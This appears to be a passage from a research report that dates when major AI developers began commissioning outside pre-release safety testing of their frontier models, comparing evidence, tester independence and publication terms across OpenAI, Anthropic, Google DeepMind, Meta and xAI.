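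Meta's list of eight may also include organisations that advised Meta without testing the model. Deloitte, Faculty AI, SecureBio and Frontier Design worked on biosecurity, but Meta described their work as including threat modelling and the interpretation of results, so some of them may not have run tests. Apollo Research, which examined deceptive alignment and loss of control, and Irregular, which ran cybersecurity evaluations, are clearer cases of testing.

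The published survey's 2026 questions on outside testing cover each company's most capable public model, but the accompanying list still has models from the previous edition, including Llama 4 for Meta. A reader relying on that list could mistakenly credit Llama 4 with eight outside testers. According to the grading sheet, the answer applies to Muse Spark, whose system card summarises Apollo's findings, so at least Apollo's test belongs to the newer model.

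### Dating the first tests

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, the same day that Anthropic released its first Claude models, according to programmer Simon Willison's blog (Willison, 2023). OpenAI reported in its system card that it had given the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, early access to GPT-4 to assess risks from power-seeking behaviour. On 17 March, ARC published a post about its evaluations of GPT-4 and Claude. ARC's evaluation team later became METR, which still lists the post on its website.

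For GPT-4, the developer reported the test and the tester confirmed it within three days. The evidence for Claude is slightly weaker. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the work on GPT-4 and Claude among past evaluations and marks it as a partnership, but gives only the date of the post. ARC very probably started testing Claude before its release, because starting afterward would have left only three days to test the model and write about it.

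A "partnership" doesn't necessarily mean that testing took place before release. METR's entry for GPT-4o, for example, is from August 2024, about three months after OpenAI released the model. Anthropic's first firm date for outside testing before release is therefore June 2024, when it released the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Future of Life Institute found that METR and the UK institute had received access to that model before deployment, and METR published its own report on 30 October.

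Google DeepMind described its outside testing in detail long before it named the testers. Several groups tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, which became generally available in the first half of 2024. They had access for several weeks, could turn off the safety filters, and had expertise in societal, cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. One was a government body, which the institute thought was probably the UK's AI Safety Institute.

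Google first named its testers in the 2026 edition, but it may have met the identified definition two years earlier. A researcher who applied that definition mechanically would date Google's adoption to 2026, even though only the names were new.

Meta's first possible instance of outside testing is in its July 2024 paper on Llama 3. The company wrote that it worked with "internal and external subject-matter experts" to help build lists of risks and focus its adversarial testing. The external experts may have used the model or only told Meta's staff what to look for. Their involvement could satisfy the loose definition but not the identified one.

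The institute found no outside testing for Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025. Meta did not answer the survey for either 2025 edition, so this finding doesn't show that no testing took place. One way to check is Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), which includes Meta's own report on Llama 4 and covers outside risk evaluation. AI Lab Watch gave Meta a very low score for risk assessment, which is consistent with a lack of outside testing, but that category also covers other practices.

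xAI has the most confusing record. It told the Future of Life Institute in 2024 that Surge and Scale, two companies that supply AI developers with training data, had helped to evaluate Grok-2 for dangerous capabilities before deployment. Yet in the same edition, the institute marked Grok-2 "No" for tests of cyber, biological and autonomous capabilities and wrote that no information on xAI's risk assessment was available. Perhaps it counted only public documents in that part. xAI's answer satisfies the loose definition, but without a stated risk it doesn't satisfy the identified one.

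According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI said outside testers of Grok 4 had more than five weeks of continuous access and could use a version without safety training or filters. No other company in that edition reported a longer period, but the institute still recommended that xAI allow more testing of future models than it had for Grok 4. xAI didn't name the testers, so nobody can ask them whether they agree with its account.

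Grok 4.1's model card, dated 17 November 2025, doesn't specify any outside testing. California began requiring developers to report the role of outside evaluators only in January 2026, so the same omission for xAI's later frontier models would be much stronger evidence that no outside testing took place.

METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments. That work shows that Google DeepMind and Meta have let outsiders examine their risks, but it doesn't confirm that anyone tested a particular new model before release. xAI isn't on that list, although METR says elsewhere that xAI has given it access to models and free usage.

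### Outside testers and independent testers

An outside tester can depend on the company whose model it tests. In its 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked companies whether independent organisations, meaning those without financial or governance ties to the company, had tested their latest model for dangerous capabilities. It also asked about each tester's financial ties, governance ties and commercial dependence on the company.

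Of the five companies in this example, only OpenAI answered tester by tester:

| Organisation | No financial ties | No governance ties | No material commercial dependency |
|---|---|---|---|
| US CAISI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| UK AI Security Institute | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| METR (did not test GPT-5.5 directly) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Apollo Research | Not claimed | Yes | Not claimed |
| Irregular | Not claimed | Yes | Not claimed |
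| SecureBio | Not claimed | Yes | Not claimed |
| Gray Swan | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| FAR.AI | Missing | Missing | Missing |

By OpenAI's account, the two government institutes were therefore the only testers of GPT-5.5 with none of these ties. Google DeepMind said it pays outside testers, checks their independence and does not make payment depend on their conclusions. Anthropic and Meta gave no information about ties. Anthropic still meets the definition of independent testing because the UK institute is a government body, and METR, which tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, does not accept payment for its evaluations.

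Whether payment should disqualify a tester is debatable. An organisation that relies on developers for income has a reason not to upset them. But if nobody could accept payment, governments and donor-funded nonprofits would have to do all the testing, and METR's decision on GPT-5.5 shows that their capacity is limited. Free model access is a smaller concern, though a strict reader could object to it too. OpenAI gives usage credits to all its outside assessors, so a ban on any benefit would leave it with no independent testers.

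Illinois's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 315, takes a middle position on auditors. From 2028, large developers must hire outside auditors each year to check whether they comply with their safety frameworks. Developers may pay the auditors, but the payment may not depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The rule covers compliance audits, not model tests. If it applied to testers, it would exclude Scale's work for Meta and might allow Google's paid testers.

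A tester with no financial ties to a developer may still be unable to tell the public what it found, because the developer can restrict publication. Anthropic's testers may publish after the company has reviewed their findings and possibly redacted them. OpenAI's testers need approval to publish results from before release, but they can publish freely about tests they run on the released model. Google DeepMind reported only that it writes its own summary and has the final say on what goes into its model card. Meta didn't specify its terms.

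The survey's wording can also make a company appear to have stopped using outside testers. Z.ai, which is outside this group of five, reported in 2025 that a research academy under a Chinese ministry had evaluated "general safety issues". In 2026 it answered that it had commissioned no independent testing for dangerous capabilities. Z.ai may have stopped using outside testers, or it may have decided that the academy's work did not fit the question.

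### The completed table

The adoption intervals below use the identified definition. They have no start dates because none of the five companies has said its earlier models went without outside testing. "Missing" means the evidence doesn't settle the point.

| Company | First announced | First reported | First externally confirmed | Adoption interval | Later flagships without evidence of outside testing |
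|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 21 July 2023 | 14 March 2023, GPT-4 | 17 March 2023, by ARC | On or before 14 March 2023 | None in the index |
| Anthropic | 21 July 2023 | June 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet; earlier company report missing | 17 March 2023, by ARC (timing inferred); 30 October 2024, by METR | Probably on or before 14 March 2023; certainly by 30 June 2024 | None in the index |
| Google DeepMind | 21 July 2023, by Google | First half of 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro, testers unnamed | Missing | On or before 3 June 2026 | None in the index, but names missing before 2026 |
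| Meta | 21 July 2023 | July 2024, Llama 3.1, role of outsiders unclear; by 3 June 2026, Muse Spark | Missing | On or before 3 June 2026 | Llama 4 |
| xAI | 21 May 2024 | 2024, Grok-2, risks not stated | Missing | Missing | Grok 3, Grok 4.1 |

The last column covers only the flagships in the four editions. Evidence is missing for most other releases and for every model released after 3 June 2026. The system cards and the government institutes' reports are the first places to look for it.

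xAI's announcement is weaker than the others, because the Seoul commitments only affirmed outside testing as good practice. OpenAI reported the practice four months before it promised it.

### When a majority had adopted it

The majority date for the announcement is certain: 21 July 2023. The majority date for the practice itself depends on the definition:

| Definition | Earliest majority date | Latest majority date |
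|---|---|---|
| Loose | 14 March 2023 | 30 June 2024 |
| Identified | 14 March 2023 | 3 June 2026 |
| Routine | April 2025 | After 3 June 2026, if ever |
| Independent | 14 March 2023 | After 3 June 2026, if ever |

A company counts as adopting the practice when it releases its first qualifying model. The earliest dates assume that every undocumented test took place. Even on that assumption, a majority of companies could not have adopted the practice before 14 March 2023, when OpenAI and Anthropic released major models, because only Meta had released one earlier that year.

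A company can meet the definition of routine only after releasing two flagships, counting from the first edition of the index. The third company to reach two did so in April 2025, so a majority could not have met the definition before then.

The latest dates are based only on documented tests. Under the loose definition, OpenAI qualifies with GPT-4, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic both qualify by the end of June 2024. This holds even if ARC's work on the first Claude models doesn't count.

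Under the identified definition, OpenAI and Anthropic still qualify by that date, but a third company may not qualify until June 2026, when the evidence covers both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Muse Spark. Only OpenAI and Anthropic are documented as meeting the routine or independent definition. If the independent definition allowed payment on terms like those in Illinois, Google DeepMind could become the third company to meet it, provided that it and its testers had no financial interest in each other. A majority of the companies would then meet that definition by 3 June 2026 at the latest.

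The most useful missing fact is the name of the government body that tested Gemini 1.5 Pro. If the UK institute confirmed that it tested the model for a severe risk before release, Google DeepMind would meet both the identified and the independent definitions by 30 June 2024. The range for an identified majority would shrink from more than three years to less than 16 months, and there would be a documented independent majority by the same date.

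Confirming that Surge or Scale tested Grok-2 for a severe risk would help almost as much with the identified definition, moving its latest date to August 2024. It probably wouldn't affect the independent definition, since both companies sell services to AI developers. Knowing who tested Gemini 2.5 Pro would be more useful for the routine definition.

The UK institute is part of a government department, so a researcher could ask it about Gemini 1.5 Pro under freedom of information law. The department might refuse, citing commercial confidentiality. Google DeepMind could also name the testers itself, as it has since done for Gemini 3.1 Pro.
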